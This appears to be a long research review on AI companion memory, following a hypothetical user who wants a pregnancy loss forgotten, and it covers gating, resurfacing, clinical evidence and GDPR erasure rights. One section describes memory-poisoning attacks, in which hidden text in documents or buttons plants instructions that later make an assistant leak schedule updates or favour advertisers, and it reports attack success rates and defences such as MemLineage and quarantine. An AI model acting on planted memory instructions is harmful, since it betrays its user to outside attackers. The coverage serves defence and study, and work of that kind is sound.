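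FENCE would probably have caught Mara's March message under health or intimate body information. It might also have caught her leave request under career and the cot refund under finances, without connecting either to a pregnancy. Broad categories can therefore remove clues that a search for one subject misses. But in March Mara wanted the companion to remember her news, and FENCE's default settings would have deleted it within a day unless she stepped in.

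The gate also makes mistakes. Three researchers labelled 1,300 test messages by hand. The local model, Qwen3.5-9B, missed 18% of their labels, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. A missed label doesn't always let a message through, because a message can fit several categories. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a stronger model, missed about 6% but was no better at avoiding false alarms.

Each of the 15 participants handled the same invented situation twice, once with FENCE and once with ordinary controls for managing memories afterwards. With the ordinary controls, only three found the memory screen by themselves. Seven typed a request to forget into the chat, and two deleted the conversation.

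| Median rating | Ordinary controls | FENCE | People who rated FENCE better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 of 15 |
| Trust | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10 of 15 |
| Understanding what the system remembers | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 of 15 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7 of 15 |

The difference in effort was small enough that it could be due to chance. The gain in understanding may come partly from the set-up screens, which explained FENCE's memory rules before people began. Each session lasted about an hour, so the study can't show whether people would still like the gate after months of false alarms. One participant said that a long chat may hold years of unrelated material, and that excluding all of it because of one remark was "not ideal". Another preferred to remove the identifying details and keep the rest.

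### Memories that outsiders plant

The app's memories of Mara came from what she wrote or what it inferred from that. But assistants also read web pages, emails and shared files, where an outsider can write text meant to end up in the assistant's memory. Security researchers call this *memory poisoning*. Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on ChatGPT in 2024 with an attack he named SpAIware, in which outside text planted a lasting instruction that affected later conversations.

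The delay makes such attacks hard to notice. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions for the assistant, and nothing happens. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions. The assistant changes its memory, and from then on the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule.

Some planted memories are advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that memory poisoning is increasingly used for promotion and warned that "Summarize with AI" buttons may secretly influence what an assistant recommends. A shop could use the same trick to make Mara's companion favour its baby clothes, so she would have good reason to ask where a recommendation came from.

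How often assistants store false memories depends on the model and the attack. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of tests. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) used simpler planted texts and found that the share stored ranged from 6% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 100% for Llama 4 Maverick. Motwani's texts were not designed to get round any defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

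### Holding suspect memories apart

When quarantine is used for security, software records where each memory came from and holds back those from outside sources until a review releases or removes them. *MemSentry* (2026) quarantines every entry from an unverified outside source, whatever it contains. *ZoneClaw* (2026) keeps such entries in a separate zone that the agent's planning and acting components can't read.

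Microsoft checks memory entries as the assistant writes them. Its software strips out text that looks like an attack and tests whether each explicit memory update fits what the user intended. It also records updates in an audit log for an organisation's security staff. Microsoft gives no figures on how many attacks these measures stop.

Sorting by origin fails if the label disappears when the assistant rewrites the material. An assistant might summarise a malicious document and save the summary as its own note, and the note would then look trustworthy. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, prevent this by making derived memories inherit distrust. Each entry has a level from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside text, and a derived entry *c* takes the worst level among the parents that influenced it enough:

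trust(*c*) = max{trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*}.

Here *w*(*p*, *c*) is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the parent *p* influenced *c*, and *τ* is a threshold that the operator sets. The simplest version gives every text in the model's context a score of 1, as Ameur and colleagues' sound rule does for erasure. Before the assistant takes a sensitive action, such as sending money, a gate outside the model checks the levels of the memories that influenced it and can block the action.

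In scripted tests of three kinds of attack, MemLineage stopped all three. A system that only verified who had written each entry stopped one, because in the others the assistant itself had written the malicious entry. Ouyang and Hou also ran a small test with live models, in which GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without MemLineage and in none with it. In six banking tasks with an agent that trusted text from its tools, the attacker's payment went through every time without MemLineage and never with it.

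MemLineage fails when it loses track of an influence. If the software doesn't record an entry's parent, the entry counts as trusted by default. Influence scores can also fade with each rewrite. If the first score is 0.9 and each later one is 0.7 times the one before, the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth rewrite would then count as trusted. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on any entry without recorded parents, but it would also block a payment reminder the user wrote themselves.

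MemLineage is also weaker than full quarantine, because the assistant may still read a distrusted entry to answer ordinary questions. The gate only limits the assistant's actions. That works for a bank transfer, but a companion hurts Mara through what it says, and the gate doesn't treat talking as a sensitive action.

Motwani compared showing the model a label with enforcing the label. Six current models acted as an office assistant over 60 sessions, with 150 planted items for each model. The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

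| Model | No defence | Label shown to the model | Label enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

A visible label was nearly enough for four of the models but not for the other two, and a user has no easy way of knowing which kind of model an app uses. The 5% for Llama came entirely from a simulated user wrongly approving requests for confirmation.

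Even when nobody attacks, models complete fewer requests on their own with enforcement. Without a defence, they completed 89% to 100% of requests correctly without involving the user, and with enforcement they all completed 86%. For most of the rest, the system had to ask the user one question, and it then remembered the answer as the user's own. Using labels without enforcement could be worse, because the system merged trusted and untrusted entries. The user's own words then inherited the untrusted label and later expired. If Mara's app merged her messages with a line from a clinic's email, it could lose what she had told it.

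### Removing a planted memory

When a reviewer rejects an entry, the app also has to remove everything derived from it, as with any other deletion. Motwani found that withdrawing a malicious source worked only if the source's label had survived the assistant's own note-taking. *MemAudit* (2026) covers cases where no label exists and harm has already happened. It estimates how much each stored memory contributed to the bad behaviour, looks for entries that fit oddly with the rest, and ranks the suspect entries for removal. In tests on two kinds of agent, this greatly reduced the attack's success.

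Some memory entries mix planted and genuine material. The recovery tool in *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, quarantines these entries for a person to review instead of deleting them.

Security and privacy can conflict. To keep an attacker from quietly erasing evidence, MemLineage never removes an entry from its log and instead adds a marker that names the entry and gives the reason for deletion. The log stores a fingerprint of each entry, not its text, but a marker that gave "pregnancy" as the reason would still preserve the fact Mara wanted deleted.

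### Who may release an entry

Somebody has to decide whether a quarantined entry is genuine. The assistant is a poor choice because the planted text may be influencing it. *ZoneClaw* gives the job to a separate program that compares outside claims with trusted ones, which saves the user effort but gives attackers another program to fool. Security staff can investigate in a workplace, but the user of a personal companion should usually make the decision.

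Users can only decide well if they see what they are approving. In *PerMIT* (2026), the system shows the user the exact text of an outside entry and, only if the user accepts it, saves that text as a new, confirmed entry. The original stays untrusted. A summary would be less safe because it could leave out the harmful part. The user also needs to know the entry's source and date, and what the assistant will be able to do with it once approved.

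Asking for approval too often makes it less useful, because people start to approve requests without reading them. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the bad requests instead of one in ten, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time instead of 5%. *memorywire* can hold every new memory until a person approves it, but this is off by default.

A memory that Mara quarantined herself needs a different kind of review. She wrote the messages about the loss, so the app doesn't have to show her the text before she restores or deletes them. A date and a neutral label would be enough, with the full text one tap away. No program should release the entry for her. If the quarantine has an end date, the app should then delete the entry or keep it blocked, whichever she chose when she quarantined it.

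## When painful memories keep coming back

All these controls depend on Mara noticing a problem and acting on it. If she does nothing, or the app misses part of what she asked for, the companion may bring up the loss while they are talking about something else. This is *resurfacing*, and it can happen even when every stored memory is accurate and up to date.

### How the loss gets into a conversation

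Most assistants retrieve memories by comparing embeddings, so when Mara mentions that her sister has had a baby, her own messages from the spring are among the closest matches. The similarity score doesn't measure whether she wants to be reminded of them.

Some systems retrieve memories by mood as well as topic. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey, describes one that gives each memory a second list of 128 numbers representing its emotion, and favours memories whose emotion resembles that of the current message. If Mara writes that she feels awful after a row with her manager, the closest match in mood may be her message from May. Developers have a reason to build this, since it raised accuracy from 37.5% to 50% on a test of whether role-played characters keep their personality type. In a companion, matching by mood would tend to bring up sad memories when the user is already sad.

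Many systems also score how recent and how important a memory is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with Generative Agents, a well-known simulation of characters who remember what happens to them. In its simplest form the calculation is

score = recency + relevance + importance,

with each part between 0 and 1. Suppose Mara says in July that she can't sleep. A remark from last week about a noisy neighbour might score 0.9 for recency, 0.6 for relevance and 0.1 for importance, which makes 1.6. Her message about the loss might score 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, which makes 1.7, so it comes first although it is older and less relevant.

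The original simulation ignored whether a memory was pleasant. A variant called NEVER gives negative memories a higher importance score when storing them, because bad events also weigh more than good ones in human memory. Those memories are then more likely to come up and to trigger "reflections", the general conclusions that the agent writes about its record. In Mara's app, a reflection might add "has had a very hard year" to her profile. The companion would read that line in every conversation, whether or not a search had returned the message behind it.

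Finally, developers may design a companion to show that it cares by remembering. *ENPMR-Bench* (2026), a test for emotional-support agents, requires the agent to pick one of the user's memories in every turn and work it into a supportive reply. Training a companion to score well on this test would teach it to bring up a memory every time it replies.

Such a companion could keep returning to the subject even if Mara never brings it up herself. If it asks her how she is coping and she answers, the app stores a new message about the loss with that day's date. This raises the subject's recency score again, which makes the companion more likely to ask again.

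### What happened on Facebook

Social media had this problem before AI companions did. In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (December 2014), the web designer Eric Meyer described how Facebook showed him a preview of a "Year in Review", an album of the user's past twelve months. His daughter Rebecca had died that year, and he had avoided making an album. The preview had her picture on it, with a cheerful line about what his year had looked like and party graphics that changed each time it reappeared.

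Meyer didn't think anyone had meant to hurt him. The code worked for most people, and software can't easily detect whether a picture has many likes because it is funny or heartbreaking. He blamed a design made only for happy users. He proposed that Facebook not fill in a picture until it knew the user wanted to see one. He also proposed that it ask people whether they would like a preview, and let anyone who declined choose between "later" and "never again".

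The replies to his post show how hard it is to get this right. One person kept choosing "I don't want to see this" for a photo of their dead parents, but the app crashed each time and the photo came back. Another, whose mother had died in February, complained that their review started in the spring, as if Facebook were "erasing my loss".

*Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?* (Pinter, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 19 Facebook users in the United States who had come across upsetting content about a former partner. Ten of them had seen it in On This Day, a feature that reposts what a user shared on the same date in an earlier year. One man was going through a divorce when it showed him a message in which his wife called him the best husband ever. The feature picked out happy posts, and this one had become painful because the marriage was ending.

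Deleting things didn't reliably help. One man scrolled back through his timeline and deleted everything he could find about a relationship, but On This Day kept showing him items from other parts of his profile. A woman who had blocked her former husband and his family still got suggestions to befriend relatives of his new girlfriend. Pinter and colleagues call these surrounding connections the *social periphery*. They resemble the clues in Mara's record, such as the cot refund. Some people blamed themselves. The woman whose words became the paper's title thought of herself as good with technology and felt she had failed.

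Facebook later made On This Day part of a wider feature called Memories, which lets users exclude particular people and dates. For *Designing for the Bittersweet*, Lustig, Konrad and Brubaker (2022) interviewed 20 people who had recently seen a Memory connected with a death, a divorce, an illness or something similar. Fourteen felt both good and bad about it, five felt good and one felt bad. Most wanted to see such posts even when they hurt, except for posts about former partners and estranged relatives, which betrayal had spoiled in a way that death had not.

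People minded painful posts much more when they were unexpected. Many disliked finding one at the top of the page when they had come to see what their friends were doing, but looked forward to one on a birthday or the anniversary of a death. One woman watched a video about her grandfather every year and didn't want to see it at other times. Time and place also mattered. A picture of a dead mother distracted one person for the rest of a working day, and a woman whose husband had left said that seeing a photo of him at breakfast could make her sad all day.

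These results probably make the feature look better than it is. The researchers recruited people who had seen a Memory the day before and chose to answer a survey about it, which leaves out anyone who had switched the feature off or left Facebook. One of the three researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. Pinter and colleagues interviewed only people who had been upset, which biases their sample the other way, so neither study can show how often reminders do harm.

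A version of the problem closer to Mara's has arisen in advertising. Golpayegani (2021), in *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms*, points out that advertisers recognise a pregnancy from a few searches but keep showing baby products after a loss, even to someone who has searched for the symptoms of miscarriage and joined a support group. *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026) examined the code of What to Expect, a pregnancy app. The app tells an advertising network which stage the user has reached, but after a loss it sends a blank instead. Few other situations produce a blank, and the week of pregnancy sent with it presumably stops advancing, so the network can work out that there was a loss and roughly when. The app appears to reveal this by accident, while trying not to disclose anything.

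Resurfacing is probably worse with a companion than with a feed, because Mara could scroll past a photograph, but a companion asks her a question and waits for an answer.

### What companion users report

Guo, He and Quan's *Before Bringing It Up* (October 2026), which distinguished permission to keep, use and mention a memory, is based on interviews with 14 users of companions and virtual characters. Six exploratory interviews led the researchers to focus on memory. They then asked eight more people about particular occasions when a companion had remembered, forgotten or brought up something, and found eight themes in their answers.

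| Theme | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Remembering can show care, and forgetting can break continuity | One person felt that a character had really lived through their shared stories |
| Carry on from the past instead of announcing that you remember it | A companion asked whether the last batch of jasmine had dried yet |
| Fit the present situation and mood | A companion asked "are you okay?" during cheerful karaoke, two days after a low mood |
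| Respect topics the user has closed | A companion kept returning to a painful experience after the user tried to move on |
| Offer control at several levels | Some wanted to edit the record, and one wanted the companion to ask before using it |
| Keep up with change | A companion still had a cold from weeks earlier on its mind |
| Don't turn an experience into a personality | A companion treated someone who was sometimes outgoing as "introverted" everywhere |
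| Recall accurately and in proportion | A character's green agate watch came up again and again |

The fourth theme matches Mara's worry. The user described a companion that brought back specific details of the experience and repeatedly steered the conversation towards it. The user also said of the companion, "he does not weigh things up". In one role-play, the character stopped in the middle of a life-or-death scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder.

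This is the most direct evidence that a companion's memory can hurt people, and there is very little of it. Guo and colleagues did not measure how distressed anyone was or for how long, and their records don't show how they recruited the participants. Several participants mainly used companions for fiction, where a badly timed memory may spoil a story without affecting the person's own life. One user reported memory problems "every three or four days", but that included all kinds of problems, such as details that turned up in the wrong task.

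*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study that used simulated users. The researchers based them on at least six months of chats with an assistant, donated by 22 people. They created 1,584 simulated users with different ways of talking, and had each one hold 60 conversations with an assistant whose memory imitated that of commercial products. In most runs, the simulated user went through a crisis halfway through, involving anxiety, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then used a method developed with three clinicians to judge whether the assistant's advice suited the user's stage of recovery.

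After an anxiety crisis, 42% of the assistant's advice to users who were ready for longer-term steps was still suited to an earlier stage. In runs where the user later reopened the subject, the figure was 26%, compared with 12% in calm parts of the same conversations. Mara might recognise a companion that still spoke to her in July as if it were May. But the study scored the kind of advice, not whether the assistant mentioned the crisis, and it involved no real people who could be upset. The assistant ran on one model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, so a leading product might do better.

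Memory systems also seem poor at tracking how feelings change. *MemEmo* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested five of them on extracting emotional information, updating it, answering questions about it and detecting conflicts in it. None scored above 45% overall. A system that fails to update a recorded mood could keep treating it as current.

*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, used a chatbot without memory because recalling past conversations might have made the participants uneasy. No group in the trial had a chatbot with memory, so the trial can't show whether this worry was justified. A direct test would compare users whose companion raises painful memories with users whose companion doesn't. That experiment would be hard to run ethically, and nobody seems to have run it.

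### What clinical research adds

Most clinical research on painful memories does not involve chatbots, but it can show how long someone in Mara's position is likely to be vulnerable and whether it is healthy for her to want the subject left alone.

*The emotional and psychological impact of pregnancy loss before 24 weeks gestation* combines the results of earlier reviews. Mara's baby was due in September and she lost the pregnancy in May, towards the end of the 24 weeks the paper covers. About 45% of women reported high stress in the first four weeks after a loss. Around 29% had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people relive a frightening event and avoid reminders of it. About 18% still had clinically significant grief an average of 3.6 years later.

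The odds of PTSD fell by about 20% with each month after the loss, according to a study that the reviewers rated critically low in quality. If that rate held steady, the odds after four months would be about 41% of where they started. For Mara, those four months end in September, when the baby was due, and the average doesn't account for that date. A companion that used elapsed time to decide when the subject was safe to bring up again would be relying on weak evidence about other people.

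Going over a painful event can help or hurt, depending on how someone does it. Lustig and colleagues report that reflecting on both good and bad experiences usually improves well-being, though mood may dip first. *Rumination*, or returning repeatedly to the worst parts of an event, has been linked to poorer health. Some of their interviewees with anxiety or other conditions said that sensitive posts affected them more than they affected most people, and one with depression thought that a reminder during a bad episode would be "a perfect storm". Facebook had no way of knowing what kind of day a user was having. A companion has more evidence because it can read what the user has just written, but an app that matches moods would use this to bring up painful memories when the user is already feeling low.

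In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, researchers trained people to stop distressing thoughts, and the scenes they feared became less vivid and less upsetting. Participants went on using the technique over the next three months, and those who had symptoms at the start were still better off. Psychologists have long suspected that trying not to think about something makes it come back more strongly, and in the classic experiments, people told not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. The researchers looked for this rebound and found none, even in people who began with high anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress.

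*The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, a review, describes similar results. People who practised suppressing imagined events that they feared later remembered them less well and felt less anxious about them. The review also calls for more experiments to establish when suppression helps. These studies suggest that Mara's wish to keep the loss out of her evenings needn't be a sign of poor coping. However, they tested people's control over their own thoughts, not the effect of someone else keeping quiet.

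Other clinical work warns against too much avoidance of painful feelings and memories. *Utility of early, short psychological care for women who experience early miscarriage*, a trial protocol, cites a list of common errors in treating grief after a miscarriage, including minimising or avoiding the painful feelings and assuming that a later healthy pregnancy will resolve them. In exposure therapy for PTSD, patients deliberately return to a feared memory because avoiding it can keep the fear going.

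But a therapist and patient agree to do this, prepare for it and can stop. *Describe Me Something You Do Not Remember* (2025), which considers using generative AI to create such exercises for people with complex PTSD, treats "fear of unintended recall" as an obstacle that the designers have to reduce. If a companion mentions the baby while Mara is choosing a recipe, she faces the memory outside therapy, without having agreed to it or prepared for it.

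### Reasons to want the past kept

For some people, painful memories are part of a companion's value. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 22 people with moderate to high social loneliness spent seven to ten days building and talking to their own chatbots on a site made for the study, then designed features they would have liked. Six wanted to remove conversations with negative content, mostly so the chatbot wouldn't bring them up again. Six others wanted a full record. One of these thought the hard times should stay along with the warm ones, since no real relationship consists only of good moments.

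Another participant wanted to block some memories for a while and reactivate them later, because what people can bear to hear changes. This is close to the quarantine that Mara could use, and it would suit both groups better than having to choose between keeping and deleting memories. But the participants were describing what they would like, and few of them can have experienced the results of either choice, because the site's chatbot didn't remember every conversation.

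Zheng and colleagues suggest that an emotional-support chatbot could prompt people to reconsider before they delete a memory, since painful memories may help them face stress. Some participants had confronted a difficult part of their lives by having the chatbot play an ex-partner or a bad-tempered adviser. But a prompt that names the memory brings it up again just when the user is trying to be rid of it, and a company whose product improves with more data has a reason to discourage deletion. A short quarantine would protect Mara from a hasty decision without pressuring her to keep the memory.

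Continuity also matters to long-term companion users. Interviewees in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* said that the companion's memory of past conversations gave the relationship depth, and some worried that the company would erase that memory, deliberately or by mistake. To someone who has told nobody else about a miscarriage, a companion that has lost all record of it might feel like a friend who wasn't listening.

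An assistant's silence about a user's crisis can be dangerous. In Min and colleagues' simulations, the assistant left out support that clinicians expected in 59% to 83% of the relevant sessions when users didn't bring the crisis up again. Most often, it failed to follow up or help plan the next steps. When users reopened the subject themselves, the rates fell to between 31% and 67%, and the assistant also gave less premature advice. A rule that a companion must never raise a painful subject would make these omissions worse. Someone who has talked about suicide may need to be asked about it again, which is a reason to treat safety separately from Mara's wish not to hear about September.

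There is less evidence that people regret deleting painful memories. The divorced man in Pinter and colleagues' study learned during his interview that he could block memories of his former wife. He hesitated because it would mean erasing 13 years of his life, and wondered "what else am I losing?" He was only anticipating regret, and none of the studies here followed people who had deleted painful memories to find out whether they wanted them back.

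### Deciding whether to bring it up

If some people want their painful memories kept but almost everyone dislikes being reminded of them unexpectedly, a companion has to decide each time whether to bring one up. Guo and colleagues turned their eight themes into a set of instructions called Reconsider, which a model reads along with the user's history and current message. The instructions tell the model to run five checks on each memory, in order. The last column applies the checks to Mara, who asks in September for ideas for a weekend away.

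| Check | Question | Mara's record |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is this, and is it still true? | The loss is true, but "Due in September" is out of date |
| Permission | May the companion use it now? | No, if her request in June still stands |
| Added value | Would the reply be worse without it? | Yes, if it would otherwise suggest a resort for young families |
| Timing | What makes this the right moment? | It affects which places would suit her, but she hasn't raised it |
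| Scope | How much does the memory really support? | It doesn't show that she avoids children |

A memory must pass every check, so however useful the loss might be for planning the trip, that can't override a request to leave it alone. The model can then ignore a memory, let it shape the answer silently, mention it without saying "I remember", or ask first. While Mara's June request stands, the model should ignore the loss and not ask about it. Without that request, it could leave out the family resort without comment.

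The researchers wrote 80 short scenarios based on the interviews and had five models answer each one twice, once with Reconsider and once with a few brief rules. Two AI judges, GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, compared the 400 pairs of answers without knowing which was which. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred Reconsider minus the percentage in which it preferred the brief rules, with ties counted in the total.

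| Model answering | GPT-6 Pro as judge | Claude Fable 5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −6.2 | +17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +21.2 | +38.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | +17.5 | +17.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +41.2 | +35.0 |
| All five | +15.3 | +22.8 |

The gains for GPT and Claude are too uncertain to count as improvements. The judges reached the same verdict on only 220 of the 400 pairs, and in a separate test each was relatively generous to answers from its own company's model. No person rated the answers, but Guo and colleagues plan to have companion users do so.

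Much of the improvement may come from Reconsider's general advice on how to talk to people rather than from its parts about memory. When the researchers removed only the parts about memory and compared the two versions on DeepSeek and Claude, the full version scored only 5.6 points higher with one judge and 7.5 with the other.

The instructions changed DeepSeek's answer in one scenario, where a user who has been anxious about an exam for two weeks says that it went well and asks for a relaxing way to celebrate. With the brief rules, DeepSeek told the user to put aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which reminded the user of both. With Reconsider, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal, a film or a walk. A companion that told Mara not to think about the baby this weekend would make the same mistake as DeepSeek did with the brief rules.

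In another scenario, the instructions made an answer worse. The user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the record contained two likely causes, a late project and a lease renewal. With the brief rules, Grok named both and asked which one the user meant. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't guess, which left the user to explain. This is the opposite of the failure Mara fears, but it could be just as unwelcome to someone who wants to talk about a loss.

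Reconsider is also only a prompt, with the weaknesses of any instruction not to mention something, but a filter couldn't judge the moment.

Neither method can determine from Mara's record whether she would like the companion to mark the date in September. Lustig and colleagues' interviewees often welcomed a reminder on a day that mattered to them, and Mara might too. Asking her in September would itself remind her, but the companion could have asked in June, when she raised the subject herself, and included "never" as one of the answers.

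## What the right to erasure covers and where it stops

So far Mara has depended on the controls the company chose to offer. If she lives in the European Union, she can also make legal demands. The GDPR gives rights to the *data subject*, the person the information is about, against the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use it. Here the controller is the company behind the companion.

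### Grounds and deadlines

Article 17 lets Mara have personal data about her erased "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies:

1. The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
2. She withdraws the consent the company relied on, and it has no other legal ground.
3. She objects to the use and the company has no overriding reason to continue, or the use is direct marketing.
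4. The company processed the data unlawfully.
5. EU or national law requires the company to erase them.
6. The company collected the data from a child who was using an online service, on the basis of consent.

Britain kept almost the same wording after leaving the EU, in its version of Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*.

Her pregnancy and its loss are health data, which Article 9 bans companies from processing unless one of a short list of conditions applies. For a companion app, the most likely condition is her explicit consent. If she gave it, she can withdraw it, which is a ground for erasure. If the company never asked for it, storing the information was probably unlawful, which is also a ground for erasure.

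Article 17 doesn't prescribe a form for the request. The checklist in *Right to erasure*, by the British regulator, the ICO, tells companies to have a policy for recording verbal requests. So the request Mara typed to her companion in June arguably counts, even though only software read it. The company would find it awkward to deny receiving a request that its own product had promised to carry out.

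The company has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex and it tells her about the extension within the first month. If she asked on 10 June, it could lawfully finish as late as 10 September, in the month her baby was due. Under Article 19, it must also notify everyone it shared the data with of the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

### Correction and restriction

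Article 16 gives Mara the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of her own. Companies have a separate duty to keep personal data accurate and up to date. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) gives an example of how a system's memory can break that duty. A user who can't eat gluten asks for a bakery to suit a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user no longer has the allergy.

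Whether "Due in September" is inaccurate depends on what the company uses it for. It is a correct record of what Mara wrote in March, but a wrong description of her in July. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned this way about exams in *Nowak* (2017), holding that a candidate can't use the right to correction to improve wrong answers afterwards, because the script accurately records what the candidate knew. A chat archive is like the exam script, but Mara has a strong claim to change a memory that the companion uses to talk to her now.

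Article 18, on *restriction of processing*, is the legal counterpart of quarantine. While a restriction is in force, the company may store the data but needs Mara's consent to do anything else with them, except for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for important public interests. Instructing the model not to mention the subject would not be enough, because the model could still use the data without mentioning them. The company must also tell her before it lifts the restriction.

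She can demand a restriction only in four situations: she disputes the data's accuracy and the company is checking it; the processing was unlawful, but she prefers restriction to erasure; the company no longer needs the data, but she needs them for a legal claim; or she has objected to the use and the company is weighing her objection. If she disputed the accuracy of "Due in September," the companion couldn't use it while the company checked. If the company never had her explicit consent, she could also choose restriction for her accurate messages about the loss, which is close to what she wanted when she thought of rereading them one day. If the company has her consent and has done nothing wrong, it doesn't have to store the messages for her this way.

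The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, describes another use for restriction in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). A company that needs time to decide on an erasure request can restrict the data in the meantime. The law firm Bird & Bird's guide, *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing*, advises companies to check whether their systems can mark data as restricted. Restriction would matter more to Mara than the final deadline, because the companion would stop talking about the baby while staff worked through her request.

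### Whether derived memories are personal data

These rights apply only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Mara's own messages clearly qualify. It is less obvious whether the texts the system wrote do, and a company might argue that its summaries are its own work.

*Nowak* is the main answer to that argument. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, as long as they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the Court added that it includes information produced by processing, such as an estimate of someone's ability to pay. A profile line describing Mara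 as depressed is an assessment of her, made by processing her messages.

An older judgment, *YS* (2014), points the other way. Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted the legal analysis in their files, and the Court held that the facts in it were personal data but the analysis itself was not. However, that analysis applied the law to the applicants' circumstances, whereas a memory summary contains only information about the user. A company would therefore have difficulty arguing that the summary is not personal data.

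The more recent *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned shareholders of a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. An EU body, the Single Resolution Board, collected their comments on whether it should compensate them and passed some on, with codes in place of names, to the firm Deloitte. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the case, makes three points that matter here:

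- A personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to whoever holds it, so nobody has to analyse its purpose or effects to show that it relates to that person.
- Data with the names replaced by codes are not personal data for everyone in every case. They may not be for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anybody.
- For the duty to inform people, what counts is whether the organisation that collected the data could identify them at the time.

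The case applied the rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the ruling carries over to private companies because the GDPR defines personal data the same way.

Neither judgment concerned embeddings. They arguably count as personal data because the app computes each one from a text about Mara and files it under her account, so the company knows whom it relates to. The test takes account of the means someone could reasonably be expected to use, and researchers have recovered short texts word for word from their embeddings, which weakens the objection that nobody can read a list of 1,536 numbers. A contractor that stores embeddings under random codes and can't look up the names has a stronger case, and after *SRB* they may not be personal data in its hands. This shouldn't hurt Mara, who can send her request to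 the company, because a contractor that stores data on the company's behalf has to follow its instructions.

The Court also remarked in *Nowak* that erasing an exam script means destroying it. The EDPB cites this passage when it discusses companies that anonymise data instead of deleting it. If the same standard applies to software, an embedding that a database marks as deleted but keeps in its index has not been erased.

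Applied to Mara's record, the rules come out roughly like this.

| Stored item | Why it is her personal data | What she can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages about the pregnancy and the loss | She wrote them about herself | Erasure |
| The companion's replies | They repeat her news | Erasure |
| "Due in September" | It describes her | Correction or erasure |
| Weekly summary and profile line | They are conclusions about her | Erasure of what concerns the pregnancy, or correction |
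| "Mara plans to quit her job" | It is a guess about her, even though it is wrong | Correction or erasure |
| Embeddings | The app made them from these texts and filed them under her account | Erasure with the text |
| Requests about the leave and the cot | They concern her and hint at the pregnancy | Erasure, if her request includes them |
| Her request to forget | It concerns her | Erasure of the text, though the company may keep proof that it acted |

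The last row reflects a second duty. Under Articles 5(2) and 24, the company must be able to show that it complied, which requires some record of the request. The date, the account and the outcome should be enough, with no mention of the subject.

### Making the erasure last

In *Proximus* (2022), the Court considered a case in which deleted data came back. A subscriber asked Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company that also published phone directories, to remove a number from them. Proximus did, but a routine update from the subscriber's own phone company included the number, and Proximus's system automatically published it again. The Court treated the subscriber's request as one for erasure and held that Proximus had to take suitable measures to tell the company that supplied the number that consent had been withdrawn. If an AI companion deletes a line from a user's profile and then rewrites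 it from an old summary, its provider has a weaker defence than Proximus did, because the update comes from the provider's own database.

The credit agency in *SCHUFA* (2023) copied records of discharged debts from Germany's public insolvency register and kept them for three years, though the register deletes them after six months. The Court found this unlawful and held that people could demand erasure. The judgment rested on German insolvency law and on the harm that the record does to someone looking for a home or a loan, so it doesn't establish a general rule that every copy must be deleted when its source is. But it makes it harder to defend keeping a fact extracted from a chat that the user deleted months ago.

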